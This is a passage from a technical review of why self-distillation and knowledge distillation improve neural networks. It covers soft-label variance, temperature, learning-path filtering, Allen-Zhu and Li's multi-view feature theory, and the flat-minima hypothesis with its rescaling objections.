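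In the example above, suppose the teacher always predicts 0.8 instead of 0.7. For a student that predicts 0.7, the soft labels give a loss of 0.526, which is too low by 0.085 however many examples there are. Hard labels give the right loss on average, with a variance of 0.15/N for N examples. The soft labels have the smaller expected squared error when N is less than 21, and the hard labels do when N is greater.

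By this argument, a good teacher gives good probability estimates, even if it isn't the most accurate. Menon and colleagues trained image networks with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer network. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a more controlled test on artificial data, the researchers distorted the true probabilities without changing which class was more likely. This kept all the teachers equally accurate, but the students did worse whenever the probabilities were distorted.

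However, *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) argues that a very large teacher can estimate probabilities badly and still provide useful, almost hard labels, as long as it tends to give the highest probability to the class that is actually most likely. This fits the earlier results in which retraining on hard predictions improved accuracy.

A more serious problem for self-distillation is that the analysis by Menon and colleagues assumes the teacher and student have separate training samples. In self-distillation, the teacher learns its probabilities from the same labels the student trains on. Suppose three of the five labels above are class 1, and the teacher gives all five inputs a probability of 0.6 for class 1. If the student gives all five inputs the same prediction, its total loss is the same with these soft labels as with the hard ones. The random error in the five labels has become an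 error in the teacher's estimate.

So when the teacher and student train on the same data, soft labels can help only if the student would otherwise have treated the five inputs differently, for example by memorizing their labels, or if the teacher also drew on other examples. The mechanism is then label averaging, applied to ambiguous labels instead of wrong ones. Menon and colleagues mention one way around the problem, cross-fitting, in which a teacher labels only examples it did not train on, but standard self-distillation doesn't do this.

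### Confident teachers and temperature

Even when a teacher classifies every training example correctly, as many do, its predictions can add information to the labels. Its probabilities still differ slightly from the hard labels, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class's score is infinitely far above the others, and training stops before that. These differences vary from example to example.

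The wrong classes keep different scores because the network uses the same features for all training images. Training on dog photographs raises the dog score for fur and pointed ears, which many cats also have. Training on a cat photograph lowers its dog score, but the gradient for a wrong class equals its probability sᵢ, so the effect fades as sᵢ approaches zero. A cat that looks like a dog can therefore end up with a higher dog score than truck score, even if both probabilities are tiny.

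Suppose a very confident teacher gives a cat the scores 15, 6 and 0, three times those in the original example. Its probabilities are 99.99% cat, 0.012% dog and 0.00003% truck. The dog is still about 400 times as likely as the truck, but both probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the student's gradient. At T = 3, softmax turns the same scores into 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The difference between dog and truck now affects training.

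Raising the temperature can also bring the teacher's probabilities closer to the true ones, since large networks are often overconfident. Menon and colleagues distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one at temperatures from 1 to 5. The temperature did not affect the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher's probabilities had the lowest squared error on test data at T = 2, and the student was most accurate at T = 3.

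Too high a temperature can be harmful. When T is much larger than the scores, Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient for class i is approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ)/(kT²)

where zᵢ and vᵢ are the student's and teacher's scores, shifted so that each set averages zero, and k is the number of classes. The student then tries to copy every score equally closely, including very negative ones. Those scores may contain useful information, but they may also be mostly noise, because the teacher's training hardly constrained them. With handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4, perhaps because they had no capacity to spare for the very negative scores.

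### How good probabilities arise during training

Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains where a teacher's useful probabilities come from by following the effect of single training steps. When a network takes a small step on example u, the log-probabilities it assigns to another example o change by approximately

η · A(o) · K(o, u) · (label of u − prediction for u)

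Here η is the learning rate and A(o) accounts for the softmax. K(o, u) is the neural tangent kernel at that point in training, and it measures how similarly the network treats the two examples. A training step on one example of a cat therefore also changes the predictions for similar cats, and the change is larger if the network's prediction for the first cat was further from the right answer.

During training, steps on an example move its prediction towards its own label, and steps on similar examples move it towards the labels typical of those examples. These two influences agree for an ordinary picture of a cat but conflict for an ambiguous or mislabelled one. When they conflict, the similar examples usually have the larger effect at first because there are more of them. As the network fits them, the difference between their labels and predictions shrinks, which weakens their influence,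 and the prediction then moves towards the example's own label. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) calls the resulting path a zig-zag.

The mislabelled cat under gradient flow follows such a path. Its predicted probability of being a cat rises from 0.5 to 0.56 by training time 1.2, mostly because of the other cats, and then falls towards zero, the value the wrong label assigns. The prediction is most informative in the middle of training, when it reflects many similar examples and only a little of the example's own label.

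Ren and colleagues observed zig-zag paths for difficult examples in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a network that classifies news articles. They then based a method, Filter-KD, on this idea. It smooths each example's predictions over the course of training and uses the result as the soft label. In their tests on several datasets and networks, with and without label noise, Filter-KD worked better than using the teacher's final predictions. This supports their account, but averaging predictions from different points in training also resembles an ensemble, which could improve the labels for other reasons.

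In this account, most of the benefit comes from similarity between examples. Training on similar examples moves the teacher's prediction for a given example closer to the true class probabilities, which reduces the variance of the student's training signal. Ordinary self-distillation benefits less than Filter-KD because it uses predictions from the end of the teacher's training, when an example's own label has the most influence.

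### Faster training towards the same solution

Lower variance might also help the student train faster without improving its final solution. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) argue in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* that this is the main benefit of distillation, and prove it in two simplified settings.

Their first model covers linear and logistic regression and related methods, without a ridge penalty. The teacher uses all the input features and the student only some of them, so this is not strict self-distillation. Suppose both train on the same finite dataset. At the teacher's solution, its errors balance out for every feature, which means that

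Σᵢ (teacher's prediction for i − label of i) · (value of the feature for i) = 0

The student's features are among the teacher's, so replacing the labels with the teacher's predictions doesn't change the sums that determine the student's solution, and training on soft or hard labels produces exactly the same student.

Training reaches the same solution with hard or soft labels, but it gets there faster with soft ones. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and with hard labels each estimate includes the randomness of those labels. Using the teacher's predictions instead removes that label randomness. Xie and colleagues prove that the average of the weights over training then varies less around the solution, and that this advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

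They prove a similar result for a student that sees a new example at every step and has a perfect teacher. This student learns faster in the sense that it needs fewer examples, which is essentially the benefit that Menon and colleagues describe. The two papers seem to disagree about whether soft labels improve generalization, mostly because their teachers have different information. A perfect teacher supplies information that the student's data lacks, while a teacher fitted to the same finite dataset without a regularization penalty only saves training time.

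In the second model, which doesn't involve random labels, the student looks for the best rank-1 approximation of a large matrix, and the teacher supplies an approximation of somewhat higher rank. Training on the teacher's version leads to the same best rank-1 approximation. Under certain conditions it is faster, mainly when the teacher has discarded many small eigenvalues that together are large. The speedup comes from the simpler target, which is a different explanation from the three claims about soft labels.

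In experiments, distillation took fewer steps for logistic regression on images of clothing and for the language model GPT-2 small, with GPT-2 medium as its teacher. The reduction for GPT-2 small was largest on text where the next word is hard to predict. This fits the variance claim, because such text has many plausible continuations and the hard label records only one.

These models support variance reduction as a reason for faster training. Similarity between classes and confidence weighting play no role in them. A student that trains faster can also look better if training stops early. But if a student in the first model had all of its teacher's features, it would converge to the teacher, so the model can't explain how the students in Furlanello and colleagues' experiments beat teachers that had finished training. Unlike the model, those networks used weight decay and, probably more importantly,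 learned their own features.

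## Learning features the teacher missed

Most of the theories so far assume that teacher and student share the same fixed features, so distillation can change only how heavily the student relies on each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, study networks that learn their features during training. They argue that two networks with the same design and data learn different features if they start from different random weights, so a student can add its teacher's features to those it learns by itself.

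### Two classes with two features each

Suppose a network has to tell cars, which have wheels and headlights, from cats, which have eyes and ears. Any one of these features is enough to identify the class, and Allen-Zhu and Li call such a feature a view. In their example, the photographs of each class divide as follows:

- 80% show both features,
- 10% show only the first,
- 10% show only the second.

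The 80% are multi-view data and the other 20% are single-view. Every photograph also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength, such as a shape in a car photograph that faintly resembles a cat's eye.

The network starts from small random weights and trains on hard labels. By chance, the neurons that produce the car score might respond slightly more to wheels than to headlights. Both responses grow during training, but the larger one grows faster. In the formal version of the model, a small response grows at a rate proportional to its cube. If the response to wheels starts at 0.011 and the response to headlights at 0.010, the response to headlights has reached only 0.024 by the time the response to wheels reaches 1.

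Suppose the network has learned wheels and ears in this way. It now correctly classifies all the multi-view photographs and half of the single-view ones. Together, these make up 90% of the training set. Once the network is confident about them, their gradients are close to zero. Only the cars without wheels and the cats without ears still influence training much, and Allen-Zhu and Li assume that there are too few of them to teach the network a new feature. The network instead memorizes these photographs using the random noise in each one. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at about 90% because the memorized noise doesn't recur in new photographs.

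Another network, with different starting weights, might learn headlights and ears. Its accuracy would be about the same, but it would fail on different photographs. An ensemble of ten such networks would almost certainly cover all four features.

### A faint feature in a soft label

An ensemble can pass these features on to a single student through its soft labels. For example, a car photograph might show wheels, headlights and a trace of a cat's eye. If each learned feature adds its strength to the score of its class, every network in the ensemble gives the car a score of 1, because each has learned either wheels or headlights. About half have also learned eyes, and these give the cat a score of 0.1. The ensemble's average scores are therefore 1 for car and 0.05 for cat, while a single network that has learned wheels and ears gives 1 and 0.

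In practice, training makes the scores larger and the temperature makes them smaller. If the car's score ends up at 3, the ensemble's soft label is 5.5% cat, compared with 4.7% for the single network. A student like the single network already classifies the photograph correctly, and a hard label would only push its cat score down, while the soft label pushes it up. A neuron can learn only from parts of the photograph it already responds to, however weakly, so this push strengthens the cat neurons that respond slightly to eyes. The student learns eyes as a feature and can then recognize cats whose ears are out of view.

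In this theory, the dark knowledge in a soft label records which other classes' features appear in the photograph. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a car whose headlights look like a cat's eyes. A network that ignores headlights can still classify the photograph as a car, but it can't reproduce a soft label that gives "cat" a probability of 10%.

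### The data model and the network

The theorems cover k classes with two features each. The 2k features are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. An input consists of k² patches, which are also vectors and correspond to small squares of a photograph. To generate an input of class y:

1. Select both features of class y, and select each feature of the other classes with probability s/k, where s is at most k^0.2.
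2. Place each selected feature in a fixed number of patches.
3. Set the strength of each feature. In multi-view data, both features of class y have a total strength of at least 1, and the features of other classes have at most 0.4. In single-view data, one feature of class y, chosen at random, has a strength of at least 1, the other has a strength of about ρ, a number below 1, and the features of other classes are very faint.
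4. Add random noise to every patch, along with up to k^(−1.5) of every feature.

A fraction μ of the inputs is single-view, and every label is correct.

Linear classifiers fail because of the small amounts of every feature in the last step. With 100 classes, there are 10,000 patches, and each can contain 0.001 of a wrong feature. A linear classifier adds these up to as much as 10, while the true features have a strength of around 1.

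The network in the theorems has two layers. Its score for class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ A(⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩)

where xₚ is a patch, wᵢᵣ holds the weights of one of the m neurons for class i, and ⟨wᵢᵣ, xₚ⟩ measures how well the two line up. The activation function A is a smoothed version of the common ReLU function. It is zero for negative inputs, z⁴/(4h³) for inputs z between 0 and a threshold h, and z − ¾h above the threshold. Small responses therefore almost vanish. With h = 0.1, the 10,000 responses of 0.001 add up to only 0.0000025.

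Two neurons per class, one aligned to each feature, are enough for a perfect classifier. The networks in the theorems have more, so a network that misses a feature had the capacity to learn it but did not.

### Four theorems on test error

For a sufficiently large number of classes, Allen-Zhu and Li prove the following bounds, each of which holds with probability close to 1.

| Model | Test error |
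|---|---|
| One network trained on hard labels | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | at most 0.001μ |
| One student trained to match the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Self-distilled student | at most 0.26μ |

All four models classify every training example correctly. The ensemble needs only a few networks relative to the number of classes. The bound holds for the ensemble's student in at least 90% of the training steps.

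The first result follows because a network learns only one of the two features for nearly every class, and a single-view input contains that feature half the time. The network therefore fails on about half of the single-view data, whichever features it learned. This fits the observation that accuracy barely depends on the random seed. Ten ResNet-28-10 networks (28 layers, ten times the usual width) averaged 81.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 points.

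The last result comes from counting the features that two independent networks learn between them. They learn different features for about half of the classes and the same feature for the rest, so together they learn about 3k/2 of the 2k features, or three quarters. A student with all of these features fails on a quarter of the single-view data, which gives an error of 0.25μ, slightly below the theorem's bound. This argument works even if the teacher is less accurate than the student, as long as the teacher has learned some features the student lacks.

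More generally, if each network learns the first feature of a class with probability p, then n networks together miss enough features to produce an error of

(μ/2) · [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = ½, this gives an error of 0.5μ for one network, 0.25μ for two and about 0.001μ for ten. If one view is much easier to learn, so that p = 0.9, the error is 0.41μ for two networks and 0.17μ for ten. The self-distillation theorem therefore also assumes that the two views are nearly equally strong in multi-view data. Without this assumption, self-distillation can still help, but less.

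By the same counting, a second round of self-distillation with another independent student should halve the error again, to about 0.125μ. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, however, repeated rounds added very little.

### A student that has already been through training

The self-distillation theorem does not describe the usual procedure, in which a student starts from new random weights and learns from its teacher's predictions. Its procedure has three stages:

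1. Train one network, G, on the hard labels.
2. Train a second network, F, on the same labels from different starting weights.
3. Continue training F to match G's predictions, without the original labels.

F learns one set of features in the second stage and adds G's in the third. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as implicitly ensembling F and G and distilling the result into F. If F and G had identical weights, the third stage would change nothing.

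In ordinary self-distillation, the student starts learning from the teacher with no features of its own. The blog post argues that the student will still learn some features because of its starting weights, and others because it has to match the teacher. This is plausible, since a label of 95% car still rewards any feature that identifies cars, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The third stage also uses a loss that can raise a class's score towards the teacher's but, unlike the ordinary distillation loss, never lower it. Allen-Zhu and Li say their method is almost identical to the original one by Hinton and colleagues, apart from a truncation that makes it more stable in theory. But this difference could matter a lot for self-distillation. Suppose F has learned to detect ears and G has learned to detect eyes. When a car photograph contains a trace of an ear, F gives "cat" a higher probability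 than G does, so an ordinary loss would train F to respond less to ears. With the one-sided loss, F can learn eyes without any pressure to unlearn ears.

The theorem therefore does not show how many features of its own a student would keep under the ordinary loss. An exact copy of the teacher would have only the teacher's features, so the student's gain depends on matching the teacher imperfectly.

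Experiments suggest that the order of the stages matters little. Allen-Zhu and Li tried both the usual procedure and the three-stage one on real networks and report extremely close accuracies, although they don't give the numbers for the three-stage procedure.

### Splitting a network's channels

To test whether real data have several views, Allen-Zhu and Li divided up the internal features of trained networks. A layer in an image network outputs channels, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. They froze the first two of the three blocks of layers in a network trained on CIFAR-100, then trained new versions of the third block on the second block's output channels.

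In one variant, eight new models each received a different eighth of the channels. In another, all eight models received the same averages, each taken over a group of eight channels. The table gives test accuracies in percent, first for a single model and then for the ensemble of eight.

| Network | Channels | All channels | A different eighth each | Averages of eight channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
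| ResNet-28-2 | 64 | 76.1 / 79.6 | 69.2 / 78.2 | 68.9 / 72.9 |
| ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 78.5 / 81.8 | 74.9 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 79.1 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 320 | 80.8 / 83.1 | 79.0 / 83.5 | 79.4 / 82.2 |

In the widest network, a model with an eighth of the channels loses less than two points, so many combinations of channels must be able to identify most photographs. The channels also differ in what they contribute, which is clearer in the narrowest network. Its models lose about seven points in both variants, but the ensemble recovers nearly all of the loss only when each model has different channels.

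This is good evidence that a class can be recognized from the data in several partly independent ways. It does not show that networks fail to learn some of them, because the experimenters chose which channels each model received. According to the theory, random starting weights are enough to make networks learn different views of the same input. Allen-Zhu and Li support this with heatmaps from ten ResNet-34 networks, which relied on different parts of the same car photographs. The heatmaps illustrate the claim directly but cover only a few examples.

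### Ensembles of distilled models

If distillation teaches a student all of an ensemble's features, several such students should have nearly the same features, and averaging their outputs should barely improve accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by distilling the same ten-network ensemble into ten students with different random seeds, then averaging the students' outputs. The table gives the test accuracies on CIFAR-100 in percent, with self-distillation for comparison.

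| Network | One network | Self-distilled | Student of the ensemble | Ensemble of ten networks | Ensemble of ten students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 78.12 | 78.94 | 81.13 | 80.35 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 73.14 | 73.57 | 76.85 | 75.60 |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01 | 79.07 | 79.43 | 81.48 | 81.56 |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03 | 82.25 | 82.51 | 83.18 | 83.36 |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17 | 83.26 | 83.54 | 84.33 | 84.27 |
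| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 83.56 | 83.75 | 84.69 | 84.87 |

Averaging ten ordinary networks raises accuracy by 4.0 points on average, while averaging ten students raises it by only 1.4. On CIFAR-10, the gains are 0.9 and 0.26 points. The smaller gains show that the students are more alike than the ordinary networks, as the theory predicts.

The 1.4-point gain is still several times the spread between seeds, but the theory predicts almost no gain from averaging students that have all the features. Either the students still miss some views, or averaging also helps for reasons unrelated to views. The drop from 4.0 to 1.4 may also have a simpler explanation, because ten students that copy the same soft labels will make similar predictions whether or not those labels teach them new features.

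The average gains in the table match one prediction of the two-view model but not another. With two balanced views per class, self-distillation should remove half as much error as the full ensemble does, and the gains are 1.9 and 4.0 points. The ensemble's student should also do as well as the ensemble, but it gains only 2.3 points. A single teacher therefore gives the student about four fifths of the benefit of ten, which the model doesn't predict. A model with more views could fit better. If each network learned 80% of the views, one teacher would supply 80% of those its student missed.

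Allen-Zhu and Li also rule out network size as the source of the ensemble's advantage. Training the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks as one large model gave 73.18%, below the 76.38% of a single network. Their case against variance reduction is weaker. One argument, from their blog post, is that an ensemble of 100 networks typically does no better than one of ten. But averaging ten independent errors already removes 90% of their variance, so a larger ensemble would have little left to gain under either explanation.

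### Artificial data without views

According to the theory, ensembles should help only if the data have several views. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with artificial inputs drawn from Gaussian distributions and labelled by small networks whose weights were not given to the learner. Across many combinations of data and learner, the ensembles scored about the same as a single network or slightly worse. In one case with correct labels, the best single network reached 80.3% and the best ensemble 79.6%.

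On the artificial data, they compared each ensemble with the best of its ten members, whereas on CIFAR they used the average member, which is easier to beat. They report that accuracy on the artificial data varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point. The best of ten would then be roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average, so some of these ensembles probably did improve on a typical member, though by less than the 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-100.

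### How realistic the assumptions are

Requiring features to be at right angles is mainly a convenience, and Allen-Zhu and Li say the proof extends easily to features that overlap slightly. But the formal model doesn't include cases like headlights that resemble a cat's eyes, where one visual pattern belongs to two classes. It adds features of other classes at random, so a car is as likely to contain part of a cat as part of a truck. The blog post's headlight example is therefore more a motivation for the theorem than an instance of it.

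The theorems also describe what happens as the number of classes, k, grows without limit, and some quantities approach their limits very slowly. In single-view data, the weaker feature has a strength of about ρ, which the main text sets to k^(−0.01). With 100 classes, that is 0.95, so the supposedly missing feature would be almost as strong as the other one. The formal conditions allow smaller values such as k^(−0.2), but that still gives a strength of 0.4. The theorems show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't establish how large its effect is on a dataset like CIFAR-100.

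Single-view examples also have to be rare in absolute numbers. In the main text's setting, the training set contains about k^1.2 of them, which for 100 classes is around 250, or two or three per class. If there were many more, the network could learn the second feature directly from them, and distillation would help less.

Missing views can explain only a small part of the errors on real data. In the theoretical model, an ensemble makes almost no mistakes, but on CIFAR-100 the ensembles in the table above removed only 16% to 20% of a single network's errors. The rest must have other causes, such as photographs that none of the networks can classify.

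The absence of label noise is an advantage here, because the theory, unlike label correction, predicts a gain even when every label is right. It also gives a reason why training the whole network would matter, since a student with fixed features can't learn new ones. (In kernel models, whose features are fixed, Allen-Zhu and Li found that self-distillation generally brought no improvement.)

Two earlier results don't fit this explanation, however. In Furlanello and colleagues' experiments, student networks kept more than a third of their gain with shuffled probabilities for the wrong classes. In Mobahi and colleagues' experiments, students improved with only the teacher's hard labels. Neither kind of label shows which other classes' features appear in a photograph. If the teacher classifies every training example correctly, as in the theorems, its hard labels are the same as the original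 ones. So even if networks do learn missed features from soft labels, self-distillation must also have some other benefit.

### Extensions since 2024

Recent papers have mostly applied the data model to other training methods. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies FixMatch, a method in which a network labels its own training data. FixMatch records the network's most likely class for a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. It then trains the network to predict the same class for a heavily altered copy, such as one with a large square cut out, but only if the network was confident enough in its first prediction.

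If the square hides the wheels of a car, the network has to use the headlights. Li and colleagues prove that the network then learns both features of every class and makes almost no errors on new data, while ordinary supervised training fails on up to half of the single-view data. They assume that there is far more unlabelled than labelled data and that each alteration removes only one feature.

FixMatch uses hard labels, so the network learns the missing features from the altered images rather than from traces in the labels. A self-distilled student may therefore have a second way to learn new features, if the teacher labels the intact photographs and the student trains on altered ones. Li and colleagues also tested a version of FixMatch that deliberately hides the parts of an image the network already relies on, and report that it generalized better than FixMatch on several benchmarks.

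Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for views in real photographs, using a pretrained ResNet-50. The network relied on a wheel in one car photograph and on a mirror, a front light or a door in others. This supports the idea that a class has several views, but it also shows a single network using at least four of them. "One feature per class" is therefore too simple for real networks, though the theory can allow for this, since Allen-Zhu and Li note that with more views per class each network would learn a subset.

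*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) uses the same data model to study altered training images more generally, as Allen-Zhu and Li had suggested. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the model to training on deliberately misleading inputs, with 60% multi-view data instead of 80%. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) applies it to recognizing inputs that belong to none of the training classes. All three start from the data model and the original theorems, so they add little evidence that real data fit the model.

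*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) comes closer to testing Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. It notes that they gave no way to estimate which views a particular network uses for a particular image, and it proposes a method for doing so. The method finds small parts of the image that are each enough for the network's prediction. Images that a network classifies as cats tend to share such parts, including the eyes, even though the method analyses each image separately. The paper also reports that networks that use more of these parts are more accurate. The theory predicts this, but a correlation between different networks doesn't show that distillation adds views.

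Other work suggests that some of an ensemble's benefit doesn't require a second set of features. *Single-Teacher View Augmentation* (2025) attaches extra linear layers to one teacher, trains them to give varied outputs, and uses those outputs in place of an ensemble's. It reports that the resulting students outperform those trained with earlier distillation methods on several benchmarks. Linear layers can only recombine features the teacher already detects, so they can't supply a view it never learned. However, they might bring out features that the teacher detects but hardly uses in its own predictions.

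## Flatter minima

Because later rounds added little, Pham and colleagues doubted that missed features explain the gain. They proposed that training on soft labels leads the student to a flatter minimum than its teacher's. A flat minimum is a set of weights around which the training loss rises slowly in every direction, and many researchers have argued that such minima generalize better.

### Measuring flatness

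At a minimum the slope of the loss L is zero, so the loss nearby depends on its curvature. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Adding a small change v to the weights w gives

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv

Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature in one direction. In a network with two weights and eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, moving the weights by 0.1 in the sharp direction raises the loss by 0.05, while moving them the same distance in the flat direction raises it by 0.0005.

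Researchers usually reduce the eigenvalues to a single number. The largest eigenvalue gives the rise in loss along the steepest direction. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, gives the average rise under random noise. If the noise in every weight has standard deviation σ, the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace.

In the usual argument for flat minima, the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 in the sharp direction leaves the trained network's test loss 0.05 above its lowest value, while the same shift in the flat direction leaves it only 0.0005 above. A second argument is that weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely without raising the loss much, so they take fewer digits to write down, and a network with a shorter description should overfit less. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017)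 traces the interest in flat minima to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s.

The first argument's assumption that the shift is about equally large in every direction fails for linear regression without a penalty. There, label noise moves the minimum further in flat directions, because the data constrain the weights less. The larger shift exactly offsets the lower curvature, so each direction adds the same amount to the expected error (the noise variance divided by the number of examples).

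### Evidence that distilled networks are flatter

The earliest of these experiments used a different kind of self-distillation. *Be Your Own Teacher* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) divides one image network into four sections and attaches an extra classifier after each of the first three. In a single training run, all four classifiers learn from the hard labels, and the first three also learn to match the final one's probabilities and internal features.

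In one experiment, researchers trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100, one with self-distillation and one without, then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights. Training accuracy dropped severely in the ordinary network but stayed high in the self-distilled one.

The extra classifiers could have made the minimum flatter without the teacher's predictions. The noise test can't rule this out, because it didn't include a network with extra classifiers but no distillation. Training the extra classifiers on hard labels alone raised the final classifier's test accuracy from 77.09% to 78.38%, and adding distillation raised it only to 78.64%. Zhang and colleagues also found that continuing with ordinary training afterwards added 0.3 to 0.7 points, which led them to ask whether the flat minimum was ideal.

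Pham and colleagues used the standard procedure, with separate teachers and students, and estimated the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10, both values were lower for the first-round student than for its teacher, in ResNet18 and VGG16. In later rounds, they fluctuated around the first student's values. This pattern is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it explains why one round helps and further rounds add little.

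These measurements are ambiguous, however, because Pham and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the student's Hessian from the hard-label loss or from the mixed loss it trained on. The student's weights minimize only the mixed loss, so they may not be at a minimum of the hard-label loss.

In *DOT*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss surface around students whose teachers had a different, usually larger, architecture. Distillation made the surface look flatter, but the students ended training with a higher loss on the hard labels than networks trained without a teacher. Their method, the Distillation-Oriented Trainer, reduces this conflict by using higher momentum for the gradients from the teacher's predictions and lower momentum for those from the hard labels. Momentum determines how long past gradients continue to affect the weights. In one CIFAR-100 experiment,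 accuracy was 72.50% without a teacher, 73.33% with ordinary distillation and 75.12% with the new method, which also produced the flattest-looking surface.

The students with flatter minima were also more accurate here, but the new method also lowered the training loss and made the student match its teacher more closely. Either change could have improved accuracy. The evidence for flatness is only visual, and none of these students had the same design as its teacher.

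### Sharper students and sharpness-aware training

In some of Pham and colleagues' own results, the flatter model is not the more accurate one. The clearest case is in their appendix, with ResNet18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23 | 197.5 | 9.2 |
| Student, one round | 95.94 | 205.8 | 11.2 |
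| Student, two rounds | 95.67 | 98.6 | 8.3 |
| Student, three rounds | 95.17 | 271.7 | 12.9 |

The first-round student is the most accurate of the four, but it is sharper than its teacher on both measures. The second-round student has less than half the trace of the first but is less accurate. The third-round student does fit the hypothesis, since it is the sharpest and the least accurate.

The table gives no spread between runs, and the trace nearly triples from the second round to the third, so the 4% difference between the teacher's trace and the first student's means little. But the hypothesis requires the student to be clearly flatter, and on this dataset the student gained 0.71 points with no sign of being so.

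Data augmentation is another exception. Pham and colleagues report that teachers trained with augmentation were more accurate than teachers trained without it but had a higher trace and largest eigenvalue.

They also compared self-distillation with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in percent, with ξ = 0.5 for the students.

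| Network | Augmentation | Teacher | Student, one round | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 95.57 | 95.84 | 96.25 |
| VGG16 | No | 94.39 | 94.50 | 95.02 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 97.15 | 97.40 | 97.42 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 96.19 | 96.49 | 96.61 |

Pham and colleagues were surprised to find that the students' minima were flatter than SAM's. Without augmentation, however, SAM improved accuracy more than twice as much as self-distillation on ResNet18 and almost six times as much on VGG16, so flatness alone did not determine accuracy. With augmentation, the two methods were close.

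Perhaps SAM helps for reasons unrelated to flatness. Or the Hessian may be the wrong measure of flatness, since it describes the loss only very close to the weights, while SAM uses the loss a certain distance away.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic problem that the same function can correspond to a flat minimum or a sharp one. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output the same but changes the Hessian.

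A network with one weight in each of two layers outputs w₁w₂x for a positive input x. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are both 4. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but both measures are about 200. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Sharpness by this measure therefore can't by itself make a network generalize badly.

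*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) replies that rescaling also changes gradients, yet gradient descent still works well. Nobody rescales a network halfway through training, so sharpness could still be informative about the networks that training produces.

Measured flatness can depend on the size of the weights, which matters for self-distillation because teachers and students train on different losses and may end up with weights of different sizes. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant doesn't change the function. If a student's weights in such a layer were 10% larger than its teacher's, their part of the Hessian would be 17% smaller for the same function. Adding noise of a fixed size to the weights would also do less damage, so the test by Zhang and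 colleagues has the same weakness. Neither they nor Pham and colleagues report the sizes of the weights.

Newer measures avoid the problem. Adaptive sharpness changes each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, this means multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight and adding the results, which gives 4 for both versions of the network. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the lowest trace that any rescaling can achieve, which is also 4 here.

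### Does sharpness predict accuracy?

Cross-entropy also makes confident networks look flat, and adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is s(1 − s), where s is the probability the network gives that class, so it approaches zero as s approaches 1. Tripling the scores 5, 2 and 0 to 15, 6 and 0 lowers this curvature by a factor of about 400 without changing how the classes are ranked.

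Granziol showed that a sharper network can generalize better than a flatter one, the reverse of the expected relationship. Weight decay keeps the scores small, which should make a network sharper even as it improves generalization. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, increasing the weight decay from zero raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08% and the largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8.

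The same effect may explain why augmentation made the teacher models in Pham and colleagues' experiments sharper, because altered photographs are harder to fit with complete confidence. It doesn't explain their main result, that students looked flatter than their teachers on CIFAR-10. Soft labels also discourage extreme scores, so this effect would make the students look sharper.

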